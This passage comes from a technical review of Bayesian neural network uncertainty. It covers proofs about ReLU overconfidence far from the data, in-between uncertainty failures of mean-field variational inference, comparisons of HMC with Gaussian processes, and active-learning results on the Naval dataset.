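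This exception is narrow for a network with a single hidden layer. The argument for odd activations still applies to every change in the mean that requires changing both incoming and outgoing parameters. In the limit of infinite width, the mean prediction can only be a multiple of this curve, plus a constant if there is an output bias. Without that bias, the mean has the same sign at every input, so it cannot fit observations of −1 and +1. On that pair of observations, Coker and colleagues' very wide ReLU network closely resembled the prior. On other datasets, it was unclear whether ReLU networks were approaching the prior, but their fit generally worsened as they became wider.

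## Proofs about confidence far from the data

An ordinary ReLU classifier becomes nearly certain of its answer as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. Averaging its predictions over Gaussian weights keeps its confidence, the probability of the most likely class, below 1, but the limit can be very close to 1. The confidence falls to the level of a guess only if the uncertainty grows faster than the network's scores or the scores return to zero.

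### Why a ReLU classifier becomes certain

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, the score of class $k$ is a linear function $v_k^\top x + a_k$ with a fixed slope $v_k$ and offset $a_k$. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this structure to prove that the confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the training data.

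Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves along a ray from the origin. The ray can't keep changing regions. There are only finitely many of them, so it would eventually have to return to a region that it had left. That is impossible because a convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Beyond some distance the ray therefore stays in one region, where the scores are

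$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,v_k^\top x + a_k.$$

The logit of the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ exceeds the others by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. With two classes and a margin of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 0.993 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=20$.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same slope within a region. It holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes tie for the largest $v_k^\top x$. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, only moves the effect further out. With a constant of 10, the network reaches the same confidence at about ten times the distance.

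To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Training the MNIST network to give low confidence on noise raised its median factor to $3\times10^{15}$, but enough scaling still made it confident. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, whose pixel values have a limited range. But when the researchers brought the scaled noise back into that range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images.

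### Averaging over Gaussian weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied the same limit for a classifier with two classes and a Gaussian distribution over its weights. Such a network needs only one score $f$, which the logistic function $s(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns into the probability of the first class. Suppose that the score at $x$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average of $s(f)$ has no closed form, but the probit approximation, which MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, gives

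$$p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \approx s(z), \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

A larger variance moves the probability towards one half. It never changes the decision, because $z$ has the same sign as $m$.

The derivation is simplest when only the last layer's weights are uncertain. Let these weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the outputs of the last hidden layer. Then

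$$m=\mu^\top\varphi(x), \qquad v=\varphi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\varphi(x).$$

Far along a ray, $\varphi(\alpha x)$ is approximately $\alpha d$ for some fixed vector $d$, because the hidden layers are also piecewise linear. The mean therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the variance in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so the standard deviation grows as fast as the mean. The factors of $\alpha$ cancel, which leaves

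$$|z| \;\to\; \frac{|\mu^\top d|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,d^\top\Sigma d}} \;\le\; \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. The inequality holds because $|\mu^\top d|$ is at most $\|\mu\|\,\|d\|$ and $d^\top\Sigma d$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|d\|^2$. Applying the logistic function to the right-hand side gives an upper limit on the confidence far from the training data.

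For a mean-weight norm of 2, this limit is about 0.96 if $\lambda_{\min}=1$ and about 0.69 if $\lambda_{\min}=16$. Kristiadi and colleagues proved a similar bound for a linearised network with Gaussian weights in every layer. That bound also depends on how much the slope of the score changes with the weights.

A network with one active ReLU unit and an output weight with mean 2 reaches the last-layer bound exactly. Its score at a positive input $x$ is $wx$, which gives the following confidence under the probit approximation:

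| Input $x$ | Fixed weight | Weight variance 1 | Weight variance 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

Confidence rises with distance in all three columns. Weight uncertainty limits the rise but doesn't reverse it, and the variance that lowers confidence at $x=100$ also lowers it at $x=1$.

### Agreement among sampled networks

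Each network sampled from the Gaussian is an ordinary ReLU classifier, so it gives one class a probability close to 1 far from the data. The average probability of a class therefore approaches the share of sampled networks that predict it. In the example with weight variance 1, that share is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 is positive, which is 0.977. This exact limit is higher than the bound of 0.96 because the bound applies to the probit approximation, not to the exact average.

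A small sample of networks can eliminate the benefit. If each network has a 97.7% chance of favouring the first class, ten independent samples all favour it about 79% of the time. When they do, their average confidence tends to 1.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a related result that needs no linearisation. It covers any finite set of ReLU classifiers, such as samples from Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble of separately trained networks. If one input feature grows without limit, and every class score depends on every feature in the region each network finally reaches, then four measures of uncertainty converge to fixed values: the highest average class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, which measures epistemic uncertainty.

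They concluded that these methods cannot reliably identify OOD inputs. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, but it doesn't establish their conclusion on its own, because the fixed value that uncertainty approaches can be high. If half of the networks favour one class and half favour the other, the average probability is 0.5 however far away the input is. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that the final value seems to depend on how much the networks disagree. In their experiment on two crescent-shaped classes, an ensemble trained to have more diverse members was less prone to large regions of constant uncertainty.

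### What the bound guarantees

The word "fixes" in the title of Kristiadi and colleagues' paper is accurate only in a narrow sense. The confidence no longer tends to exactly 1, but nothing in the theorem makes the limit low. In a Laplace approximation with prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance is

$$\lambda_{\min} = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2 + h_{\max}},$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the data's part of the loss. With a prior variance of 1 and $h_{\max}=99$, it is 0.01. For a mean-weight norm of 2, the upper limit on the confidence then differs from 1 by only about $10^{-14}$. The actual limit may be much lower in directions where the weights are less certain, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

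A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but only up to a point, because $\lambda_{\min}$ cannot exceed $1/h_{\max}$. It also lowers confidence near the data, so Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance by balancing the fit to validation data against uncertainty on noise images. They tested the last-layer method on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, using noise images scaled up by a factor of 100 as the distant inputs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes.

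| Source of the two classes | Ordinary network: test images | Ordinary network: scaled noise | Last-layer Laplace: test images | Last-layer Laplace: scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% |

Mean confidence on distant noise fell to about 50% in three of the four cases. On ordinary test images it fell by 19 to 28 percentage points, even though the probit approximation leaves every decision unchanged.

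The proof covers only classification with two classes. In tests with all ten CIFAR-10 classes and noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced the mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. On the ten MNIST digits, the same method left the confidence at 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all layers that kept some of the covariances between weights reduced it to 55.6%, well above the 10% of a uniform guess.

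The theorem also does not cover gaps in the data, because it describes only the limit as an input moves away from the origin. Independent Gaussian weights satisfy its conditions as long as every variance is positive. The confidence of a one-layer mean-field network can therefore approach a limit below 1 far from the origin, even though the network cannot represent high uncertainty in a gap around the origin.

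### Adding infinitely many ReLU units

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, acknowledged that the earlier limit could remain well above one half. They therefore added an independent GP to the trained network's score. The GP has mean zero and a variance that grows with the cube of the distance, so the score's standard deviation eventually outgrows its mean.

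For one input, the GP comes from ReLU units with kinks spread evenly along the whole line, pointing away from the origin on both sides. Each unit has an independent random output weight. At a positive input $x$, a unit with its kink at $c$ contributes only if $c$ is less than $x$, and its output is then $x-c$. As the spacing between the kinks shrinks, with the weight variances reduced in proportion, the variance becomes

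$$\tau^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\tau^2x^3}{3},$$

where $\tau^2$ sets the overall scale. A finite set of units cannot produce this growth. Once $x$ has passed the last kink, no more units switch on, and the variance is only quadratic in $x$.

Making an ordinary ReLU network infinitely wide does not help either, because its kinks stay concentrated near the origin and its variance still grows quadratically. Both the even spacing of the kinks and their infinite number matter.

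With the extra GP, the score's mean grows like $\alpha$ and its standard deviation like $\alpha^{3/2}$. The ratio $z$ therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the probability tends to $s(0)=1/2$. For $C$ classes the limit is $1/C$. The proof uses a linearised network and an extension of the probit approximation to several classes.

In the example with weight variance 1, adding the GP with $\tau^2=1$ changes the confidence to 0.83 at $x=1$, 0.82 at $x=10$, 0.63 at $x=100$ and 0.54 at $x=1{,}000$. The confidence falls slowly, though it would fall faster with a larger $\tau^2$.

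The added variance is zero at the origin and small nearby. If the data are centred there and suitably scaled, the method can therefore extend a trained network without retraining it, and the predictions near the data change little. It also adds little variance in a gap in the middle of the data. With observations at −1 and +1, the GP adds a variance of $\tau^2/3$ at each observation but none at the midpoint.

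To affect inputs closer to the data, Kristiadi and colleagues applied the same construction to the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the inputs. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For networks trained on MNIST, the extension reduced this share from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, it barely changed the share, from 29.8% to 29.6%. Also using noise images to set the scale of the added variance reduced the CIFAR-10 share to 24.2%, but made the predicted probabilities on familiar data slightly less accurate.

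Low confidence far from the data isn't appropriate for every problem, although Hein and colleagues treat it as a minimal requirement for any classifier. A classifier that predicts from rainfall whether a river will flood should not give even odds for the heaviest storm ever recorded. Assigning equal probability to every class makes sense when nothing is known about how the classes continue beyond the data, but the extension does this far from the data in every direction.

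### Regression and other activation functions

In regression, a ReLU network's error bars widen as its standard deviation grows. A classifier's confidence doesn't show this growth because it depends on the ratio of the mean score to the standard deviation, and both grow together.

If a GP has a stationary kernel whose correlations fade with distance, its posterior mean and variance return to their prior values far from the data. The prior mean is usually zero, so when such a GP supplies the score of a two-class classifier, the probability far away is one half by symmetry. This doesn't require the variance to grow, because the mean goes to zero. The same is true of infinitely wide periodic networks whose weight prior has a density.

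Bounded, S-shaped activations such as tanh lead to a third kind of behaviour. Along almost any ray, the total input to each first-layer unit grows towards plus or minus infinity, so its output approaches +1 or −1. The inputs to all later layers then stop changing, and the score settles at a fixed value. For one hidden layer with incoming weights $u_j$, output weights $v_j$ and output bias $b$, this value is

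$$f(\alpha x)\;\to\; b+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j^\top x).$$

The confidence of a single tanh classifier therefore stays below 1, but it can be very close to 1. If 50 units each contribute 0.2 with the same sign, the score is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. Averaging over weights lowers the confidence only if the sampled networks converge to different scores.

The variance in regression also levels off. Meronen and colleagues show this in a one-dimensional comparison, where models with S-shaped activations saturate outside the data while the ReLU model extrapolates the local trend. The variance can be calculated exactly with Williams' kernel for the error function, which has a similar shape to tanh. With noise-free observations at −1 and +1, every variance in the prior equal to 1 and no output bias, the posterior variance is 0.14 at $x=3$ and 0.29 at $x=10$, and it approaches 0.36 as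 $x$ grows. The prior variance of the output approaches 1, so the two observations remove 64% of it far from the data.

The table compares the models far from the data. The last two rows assume that there is no output bias.

| Model | Variance in regression | Probability from a two-class Bayesian classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Grows quadratically | Tends to a limit that can be close to 0 or 1 |
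| ReLU network with the extra GP | Grows cubically | Tends to one half |
| Tanh network | Levels off | Levels off, not necessarily near one half |
| Infinitely wide periodic network, weight prior with a density | Returns to its prior value | Tends to one half |
| Radial-basis network | Falls to zero | Tends to one half |

With radial-basis units, a Bayesian neural network can have low confidence far from the training data even when its sampled networks agree. Hein and colleagues proved that even a single radial-basis classifier, with one centre at each training point, tends to uniform probabilities far from the data because all its scores approach zero. In a Bayesian version with two classes, every sampled network also gives a probability of one half there. A detector that looks for low confidence would flag a distant input, but one that looks for disagreement between the networks would not.

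## Controlled experiments on small problems

For a network with a few hundred weights and one or two inputs, researchers can get close to the true posterior by running HMC for a long time. If the layers are wide, they can also check HMC's predictions against those of the exact GP. They can then distinguish errors of the approximation from properties of the model. These experiments also show which approximation an optimiser finds in practice, which the proofs about networks with two hidden layers don't establish.

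Even at this scale, a reliable reference takes a lot of computation. Foong and colleagues drew 250,000 HMC samples for a network with 201 weights and biases, and a million for a network with 2,751. For deeper networks they relied on the GP alone, because they could not be sure HMC would converge.

### Two clusters on a sine wave

In their workshop paper, Foong and colleagues took noisy observations of a sine wave at two separate clusters of inputs. They fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units using several inference methods. Every method used the same model and the true noise level of 0.1.

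| Method | Error bars at the clusters | Error bars in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | Narrow | Wider |
| Linearised Laplace, full covariance | Narrow | Wider |
| Variational inference, full covariance | Slightly too wide | Wider |
| MFVI | About the same as in the gap | About the same as at the clusters |

HMC's predictions showed in-between uncertainty, so the model and prior allow it. The two Gaussian approximations that kept the covariances between weights reproduced it, at least roughly. MFVI did not, even though the proofs about one hidden layer apply to ReLU networks and not to tanh networks.

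Foong and colleagues also identified which independence assumption suppresses in-between uncertainty by training three ReLU networks on the same data. The first used MFVI for all its weights. The second had fixed incoming weights and used MFVI only for the output weights. Both had a convex variance, with no rise in the gap. The third also had fixed incoming weights, but its output weights had an exact Gaussian posterior with all the covariances, and its uncertainty did rise in the gap. Covariances between the output weights were therefore enough to restore in-between uncertainty, even with no uncertainty in the hidden layer.

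The hidden layer can contribute too, because the position of a kink is uncertain when it lies in a gap. Foong and colleagues illustrate this with two ReLU units, but one is enough. Let $f(x)=w\,\max(0,x-c)$, and suppose the data are $f(-1)=0$ and $f(1)=1$. The kink $c$ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, as long as the output weight is $w=1/(1-c)$.

| Kink $c$ | Matching weight $w$ | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1)$ if $w$ stays at 1 |
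|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Changing $w$ along with $c$ gives functions that fit both observations but disagree at the midpoint, whereas changing $c$ alone breaks the fit at $x=1$. A mean-field approximation must therefore either fit the data badly or leave almost no uncertainty about the kink. Foong and colleagues report that in practice MFVI switches off some hidden units, so only the remaining weights need very small variances.

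They also note an apparent exception, a 2015 plot by Duvenaud and Adams in which a mean-field network did show in-between uncertainty. But its units were radial-basis functions, which can vary in a gap without affecting the fit at the data.

### Overconfidence with one to ten hidden layers

The experiments in the later paper by Foong and colleagues had two inputs and two clusters, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The networks had 50 ReLU units in each hidden layer. To compare the methods, they defined the overconfidence ratio

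$$\gamma(x) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the exact GP at } x}{\text{standard deviation of the approximation at } x}$$

and calculated it at 300 evenly spaced points on the line through both clusters. A ratio of 10 means that the error bars are a tenth of the correct width. The GP was the infinitely wide limit of the network being tested, with the same depth and prior.

HMC agreed closely with the GP for networks with one and two hidden layers. MFVI and Monte Carlo dropout were often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the data clusters and somewhat underconfident within them. Adding layers, up to ten, did not fix either error.

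In a simplified version of the problem, each cluster is replaced by one observation at its centre, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. With one hidden layer and the prior from this experiment, the exact standard deviation rises from about 0.1 at the observations to 2.3 at the midpoint. If a mean-field network matched the value of 0.1 at both observations, the theorem for one hidden layer would limit it to 0.14 at the midpoint, about 16 times too small. To reduce the overconfidence to a factor of 10, the network would need a standard deviation of about 0.16 at each observation, which is larger than the exact value. The theorem therefore predicts the combination of errors that Foong and colleagues measured with one layer. The combination persisted with more layers, although no theorem requires it there.

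For the comparison across depths, the weight variance was reduced as layers were added, so that the prior standard deviation of the output at the clusters stayed between 10 and 15. With one hidden layer, the weight variance before division by the layer's width was 16. Keeping that value for ten layers would have given a prior standard deviation of about 136,000.

They then repeated the experiment with a weight variance of 2 at every depth, which gives a much narrower prior. Both methods were less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at them, especially in deeper networks. The overconfidence fell partly because the exact uncertainty between the clusters is smaller under this prior. In the simplified version with one hidden layer, the exact standard deviation at the midpoint falls from 2.3 to about 0.6, so narrow error bars there are less wrong. The size of the overconfidence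 therefore depends on the prior, and a factor of 10 does not hold in general.

To test whether the result held beyond lines through the origin, where the mean-field theorem applies, Foong and colleagues placed pairs of clusters at random positions in five dimensions and examined the lines joining them, most of which miss the origin. They drew the outcomes from the GP itself, so the model was correct. With one hidden layer, MFVI and dropout were often more confident between the clusters than at them. With three, both still underestimated the uncertainty between the clusters, or were sometimes just as uncertain at the data as between the clusters.

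### A good solution that training abandons

Foong and colleagues also investigated whether the approximating family, the optimiser or the ELBO was responsible for the failure in deeper networks.

They tested each family by fitting the approximation directly to the variance of a GP trained on two clusters, using the squared error at 40 points as the loss. With one hidden layer, the variance of both mean-field Gaussians and dropout was too low near the middle of the gap and too high further out, and dropout's variance was nearly constant. With two hidden layers of 50 units, both families matched the target mean and variance, without the enormous widths that the existence proof might require.

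Next, they used such a solution as the starting point for ordinary training. They drew a dataset from the GP prior, gave the network the true noise variance, and trained it for 50,000 steps to match the mean and variance of the exact GP posterior. A solution chosen for its predictions may have weights far from the prior, so switching abruptly to the ELBO could have caused problems. They therefore blended the two objectives, with 90% of the old and 10% of the new for 10,000 steps, then 80% and 20%, and so on. The final 100,000 steps used only the ELBO.

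For both MFVI and dropout, the optimiser started at a good approximation but moved away from it, and the in-between uncertainty had disappeared by the end. Difficulty finding a good approximation therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Foong and colleagues conclude that the objective is at least part of the cause. A likely reason is the KL penalty on the many precisely set weights that the good solution needs. The test covered only two-layer networks on a small synthetic problem, so it does not show that the ELBO behaves this way for every architecture.

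Farquhar and colleagues published a more favourable example. They trained mean-field networks with 100 units per layer on 1,500 noisy observations of a sine wave, in two clusters with a gap from −1.4 to 1. The error bars widened in the gap when the network had three hidden layers, though less than under HMC, but not when it had one. The plot comes from a single training run, which is enough to show that such networks exist. They also modified the objective by setting its temperature, which changes the balance between the prior and the data, to 65 after trying a range of values. The ordinary ELBO has a temperature of 1.

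The two results are compatible. In the simplified two-cluster example, the exact standard deviation rises 23-fold from the data to the midpoint. An approximation whose error bars only doubled in width would appear to have in-between uncertainty, but its error bars at the midpoint would still be more than ten times too narrow. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MFVI does not perform particularly well on small regression problems.

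### The cost of ignoring correlations in deeper networks

To test whether depth reduces the need for correlated weights, Farquhar and colleagues examined the posterior distribution of the weights. They used the two moons task, which is to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, with 500 training points. Their networks had one to ten hidden layers and about 1,000 weights each. They drew 1,000 HMC samples from the posterior of each network and repeated this 20 times.

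They then fitted two Gaussians to the samples. One, $q_{\text{full}}$, had all the covariances between weights, and the other, $q_{\text{diag}}$, had none. Two numbers measured how much was lost by leaving out the covariances:

$$E_W = W(p,q_{\text{diag}}) - W(p,q_{\text{full}}), \qquad E_{KL} = \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{full}}\,\|\,q_{\text{diag}}).$$

Here $p$ is the posterior, as represented by the samples, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Both numbers were large for shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth. This happened with ReLU, two versions of leaky ReLU (which has a smaller but nonzero slope for negative inputs), and no activation function.

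Some of the samples from the deepest networks are doubtful. The accuracy of the ReLU networks fell from 99.1% with one hidden layer to 74.6% with ten, a sign that HMC was no longer sampling well. Poor sampling can't explain the whole trend, because the leaky ReLU networks with a negative slope of 0.5 showed the same decline even though their accuracy was at least 98.4% at every depth.

A more serious limitation is that Farquhar and colleagues started every chain at a solution found by MFVI, so that HMC would quickly reach a region of high probability. If the samples had more than one peak, they kept only the largest. This suits their aim, since variational inference also tends to settle on one peak. But MFVI is designed to find regions where treating the weights as independent works well, so the chains may have explored parts of the posterior with unusually weak correlations.

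Width changed along with depth. To keep about 1,000 weights, a network with one hidden layer needs a few hundred units, while one with ten needs about ten per layer. The experiment therefore shows that deep, narrow networks have peaks with weak correlations, but it doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

Their other small test compared variational inference with and without covariances on Iris, where the task is to identify three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. The networks had only four units per layer because full-covariance training is unstable in larger networks. With one hidden layer, the version with covariances predicted the test flowers better. With two or more, the version without them (MFVI) did as well. Many runs failed at greater depths, so Farquhar and colleagues trained each network 100 times and reported the ten best runs. They describe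 the result as a comparison of the best cases. The test flowers also came from the same range as the training flowers, so the scores are weak evidence about uncertainty in regions without data.

### Closeness in weights and closeness in predictions

Depth did not improve the overconfidence ratio, which compares predictions, but it did improve $E_W$ and $E_{KL}$, which compare distributions of weights. An approximation can do well on one type of measure and badly on the other.

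Two distributions of weights can be far apart yet give identical predictions. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, and so does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights.

Conversely, a small error in the weights can ruin the predictions. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights with mean zero and variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of −0.00099, almost impossible to notice in any single pair. At a training input, let the output be the sum of all the weights divided by $\sqrt{1000}$. In the gap, let it be the same sum with half of the signs reversed. The negative correlations nearly cancel the output's variance at the training input but hardly affect it in the gap.

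| | Standard deviation at the data | Standard deviation in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distribution | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Best independent Gaussians | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For this distribution, both MFVI and Farquhar and colleagues' procedure would select the independent approximation in the table. Its $E_{KL}$ is only about 4, or 0.004 per weight, but the tenfold difference in uncertainty between the data and the gap has disappeared. An approximation can therefore lose all in-between uncertainty with a KL divergence of only a few units, because the correlations act together at the training inputs.

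The HMC study suggests that a deep network has regions of weight space where independent Gaussians fit fairly well, but unlike the overconfidence tests, it does not show whether error bars widen in a gap in the training data.

### A test outside the training range

*The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) reports that HMC was often more overconfident than MFVI, most of all outside the training range. If HMC represents the true posterior, this surprising result would mean that exact inference gives worse uncertainty estimates than a crude approximation.

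The experiments used 500 simulated noisy observations of $\sin(10x)\,x^2$ and measured coverage, the share of points that fall inside the 95% intervals, which should be about 0.95. One experiment used one to six hidden layers of 20 units, with test points from the same range as the training data. With ReLU units, the error and coverage of MFVI generally improved with depth, while HMC got worse. HMC with ReLU units was also more than 15 times slower with six layers than with one.

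To test the networks outside their training range, Sheinkman and Wade rescaled the inputs, trained on those between −1.7 and 1.7, and tested on those from −2.8 to −1.7 and from 1.7 to 1.9. These networks had a single hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units. In their summary, they say that greater depth improved MFVI in this test, but the networks they compared differed in width.

HMC with ReLU units had a lower prediction error than any of the mean-field networks, but its coverage fell to almost zero. With 200 units, neither HMC nor MFVI showed the expected rise in uncertainty outside the data. As the width increased, MFVI with ReLU units gave the best balance of accuracy and coverage.

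These findings are consistent with the results on gaps, because all the test points lie beyond the ends of the data, most of them on the left, and the one-layer theorems allow the variance of a mean-field network to grow there. Such a network can have good coverage outside the range of the data and still have no in-between uncertainty.

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that HMC may have failed to explore the posterior, which has many separate peaks. This is plausible because their runs were short. They drew 2,000 samples, after 1,000 warm-up steps, for a network with 2,000 hidden units and about 6,000 weights and biases. Foong and colleagues drew 250,000 samples for a network with about 200 parameters.

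One of the paper's own checks, however, suggests that the HMC chains were not stuck at different peaks with different predictions. If they had been, combining them should have widened the error bars. But restarting HMC from ten random points for the network with 20 units and combining the results hardly changed the error or coverage. Averaging ten MFVI runs did widen the error bars and improved the coverage. The HMC chains might all have missed the same part of the posterior, or the posterior itself might be narrow.

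The prior on the noise could narrow the model's uncertainty. Sheinkman and Wade let the model learn the noise level, starting from a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.001, and describe the true noise as $N(0, 0.25)$. If both numbers are standard deviations, as the notation in their first version suggests, the prior's scale is far too small. For 370 observations and residuals of size 0.25, the prior and the data together favour a noise level of about 0.07. A model that underestimates the noise by a factor of nearly four will also be too certain about the function. If the numbers are variances, the favoured level is 0.41 instead of 0.5, and the effect is mild.

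An overly small noise level would also help to explain why HMC's intervals for the function were too narrow inside the training range. MFVI had the same noise prior, but it treats the weights as independent and so cannot constrain the function as tightly at the data. MFVI's better coverage could therefore result from two errors that partly cancel.

The prior on the weights is another likely cause. The conference version of the study, by Sheinkman and Wade, in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the incoming weights and hidden biases a variance of 1/4 each, and the output weights a variance of 4 divided by the width. As the width grows, the kinks at position $c$ then add variance to the slope of the function at a rate of

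$$\tau^2(c) = \frac{2}{\pi(1+c^2)^2}$$

per unit of input. This is 0.64 at the origin but only 0.04 at $c=-1.7$, where the data end, and it keeps falling beyond that. Suppose that the data determine the function's value and slope at −1.7 exactly. The remaining standard deviation at the farthest test point, −2.8, is then only 0.11, compared with 2.2 under the prior. Under this prior, a function that oscillates throughout the training range should become almost straight just outside it. Even a perfect sampler could therefore be overconfident there.

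These explanations could all be true, and the published results do not distinguish between them. For the widest networks, a direct check would be to compare HMC with an exact GP that has the same priors and a fixed, correct noise level. If the GP had wide error bars where HMC had narrow ones, the sampler would be the cause. Without that check, the study is good evidence that short HMC runs are an unreliable reference for large networks, but weak evidence that MFVI represents the posterior better.

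### Effects of the activation function

The clearest difference between activation functions in Sheinkman and Wade's study appeared in wide networks with one hidden layer. Mean-field networks with sigmoid units, which are S-shaped and range from 0 to 1, made reasonable predictions at small widths, but their predictions returned to the prior at 1,000 or 2,000 units. Coker and colleagues' theorem describes this behaviour, and it applies here because a sigmoid is an odd function plus a constant. Their proof would need a width far above 250,000 for 500 observations, but in practice 1,000 units were enough. Mean-field networks with ReLU units still fitted the data at these widths, and so did HMC with either activation.

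With two to six hidden layers of 20 units, the choice of activation function affected the predictions less, but HMC took roughly twice as long with sigmoid units as with ReLU.

The conference version repeats the experiments with Student-t priors on the weights, which have heavier tails than Gaussian priors, and reports no consistent difference between the two. However, wide sigmoid networks sampled with HMC had a much larger prediction error outside the training range under Gaussian priors than under Student-t priors.

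The activation function can also interfere with the approximation. When Foong and colleagues repeated their sine-wave experiment with ReLU units, the error bars of the linearised Laplace approximation had sudden jumps. The variance depends on the gradient of the output with respect to each weight and bias. For a hidden bias, this gradient equals the unit's output weight where the unit is on and zero where it is off. The variance therefore jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, even though the network's prediction is continuous. The GP for ReLU units had smooth error bars that widened in the gap, so the jumps came from the linearisation and not from the posterior. Because of these jumps, Foong and colleagues used only tanh units in their other tests of the method.

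The activation function also affects training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* trained networks with both Markov chain methods and variational inference, and found that the choice of activation strongly affected convergence, accuracy and the uncertainty estimates. Two trained networks with different activations can therefore differ both because one trained better and because the activations imply different priors on functions.

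## Tests on real data: choosing what to label and detecting unfamiliar inputs

With real data, researchers can rarely compare a network's error bars with the exact ones, so they usually judge the uncertainty by how useful it is for tasks such as choosing which points to label next or recognising unfamiliar inputs. On some regression datasets, the failures from the small experiments reappear in extreme form. Results on images are more mixed, partly because most image tests do not measure uncertainty in gaps in the training data.

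### Choosing points to label on the Naval dataset

In active learning, a program decides which inputs to have labelled, often by picking those with the highest predictive variance. Foong and colleagues studied this on Naval, a regression dataset about the maintenance of ships' propulsion plants. It has 14 input variables and 11,934 points. They chose it because they had seen active learning with approximate BNNs fail on it. Most of the variance in the inputs is along a single direction, so many points lie roughly between others.

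Each run started with five randomly chosen labelled points. The researchers trained a model on them, added the unlabelled point with the highest predictive variance, and trained again, repeating this until they had added 50 points. As a baseline, they added 50 random points instead. They used the infinitely wide GP in place of the exact posterior, because HMC would have taken too long to converge at every step.

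The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data, averaged over 20 runs. The data are normalised, so a model that always predicts zero would have an error of about 1.

| Hidden layers | GP: chosen points | GP: random points | MFVI: chosen points | MFVI: random points | Dropout: chosen points | Dropout: random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
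| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing points by variance instead of at random cut the GP's error to about a third. For one-layer MFVI, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, barely better than ignoring the inputs. The network could fit the data, since its error with random points was close to the GP's, so the high error came from the points chosen using its variance.

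The chosen points show how this happened. The inputs form clusters, each containing points at roughly the same distance from the origin. Because the data are centred, clusters near the origin are in a sense between the others. The GP picked points from every cluster, typically at its corners. One-layer MFVI picked no points from many clusters, including all those closest to the origin, and too many from clusters far out. One would expect this from a method that cannot represent high variance in the middle of the data.

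Dropout also missed many clusters, but for a different reason. Its uncertainty stayed high at clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept choosing points from them. It sometimes chose points near the origin, even though its variance is a convex function of the input. Foong and colleagues suggest that the minimum of this function may lie away from the origin, or that the function may be shaped like a long valley.

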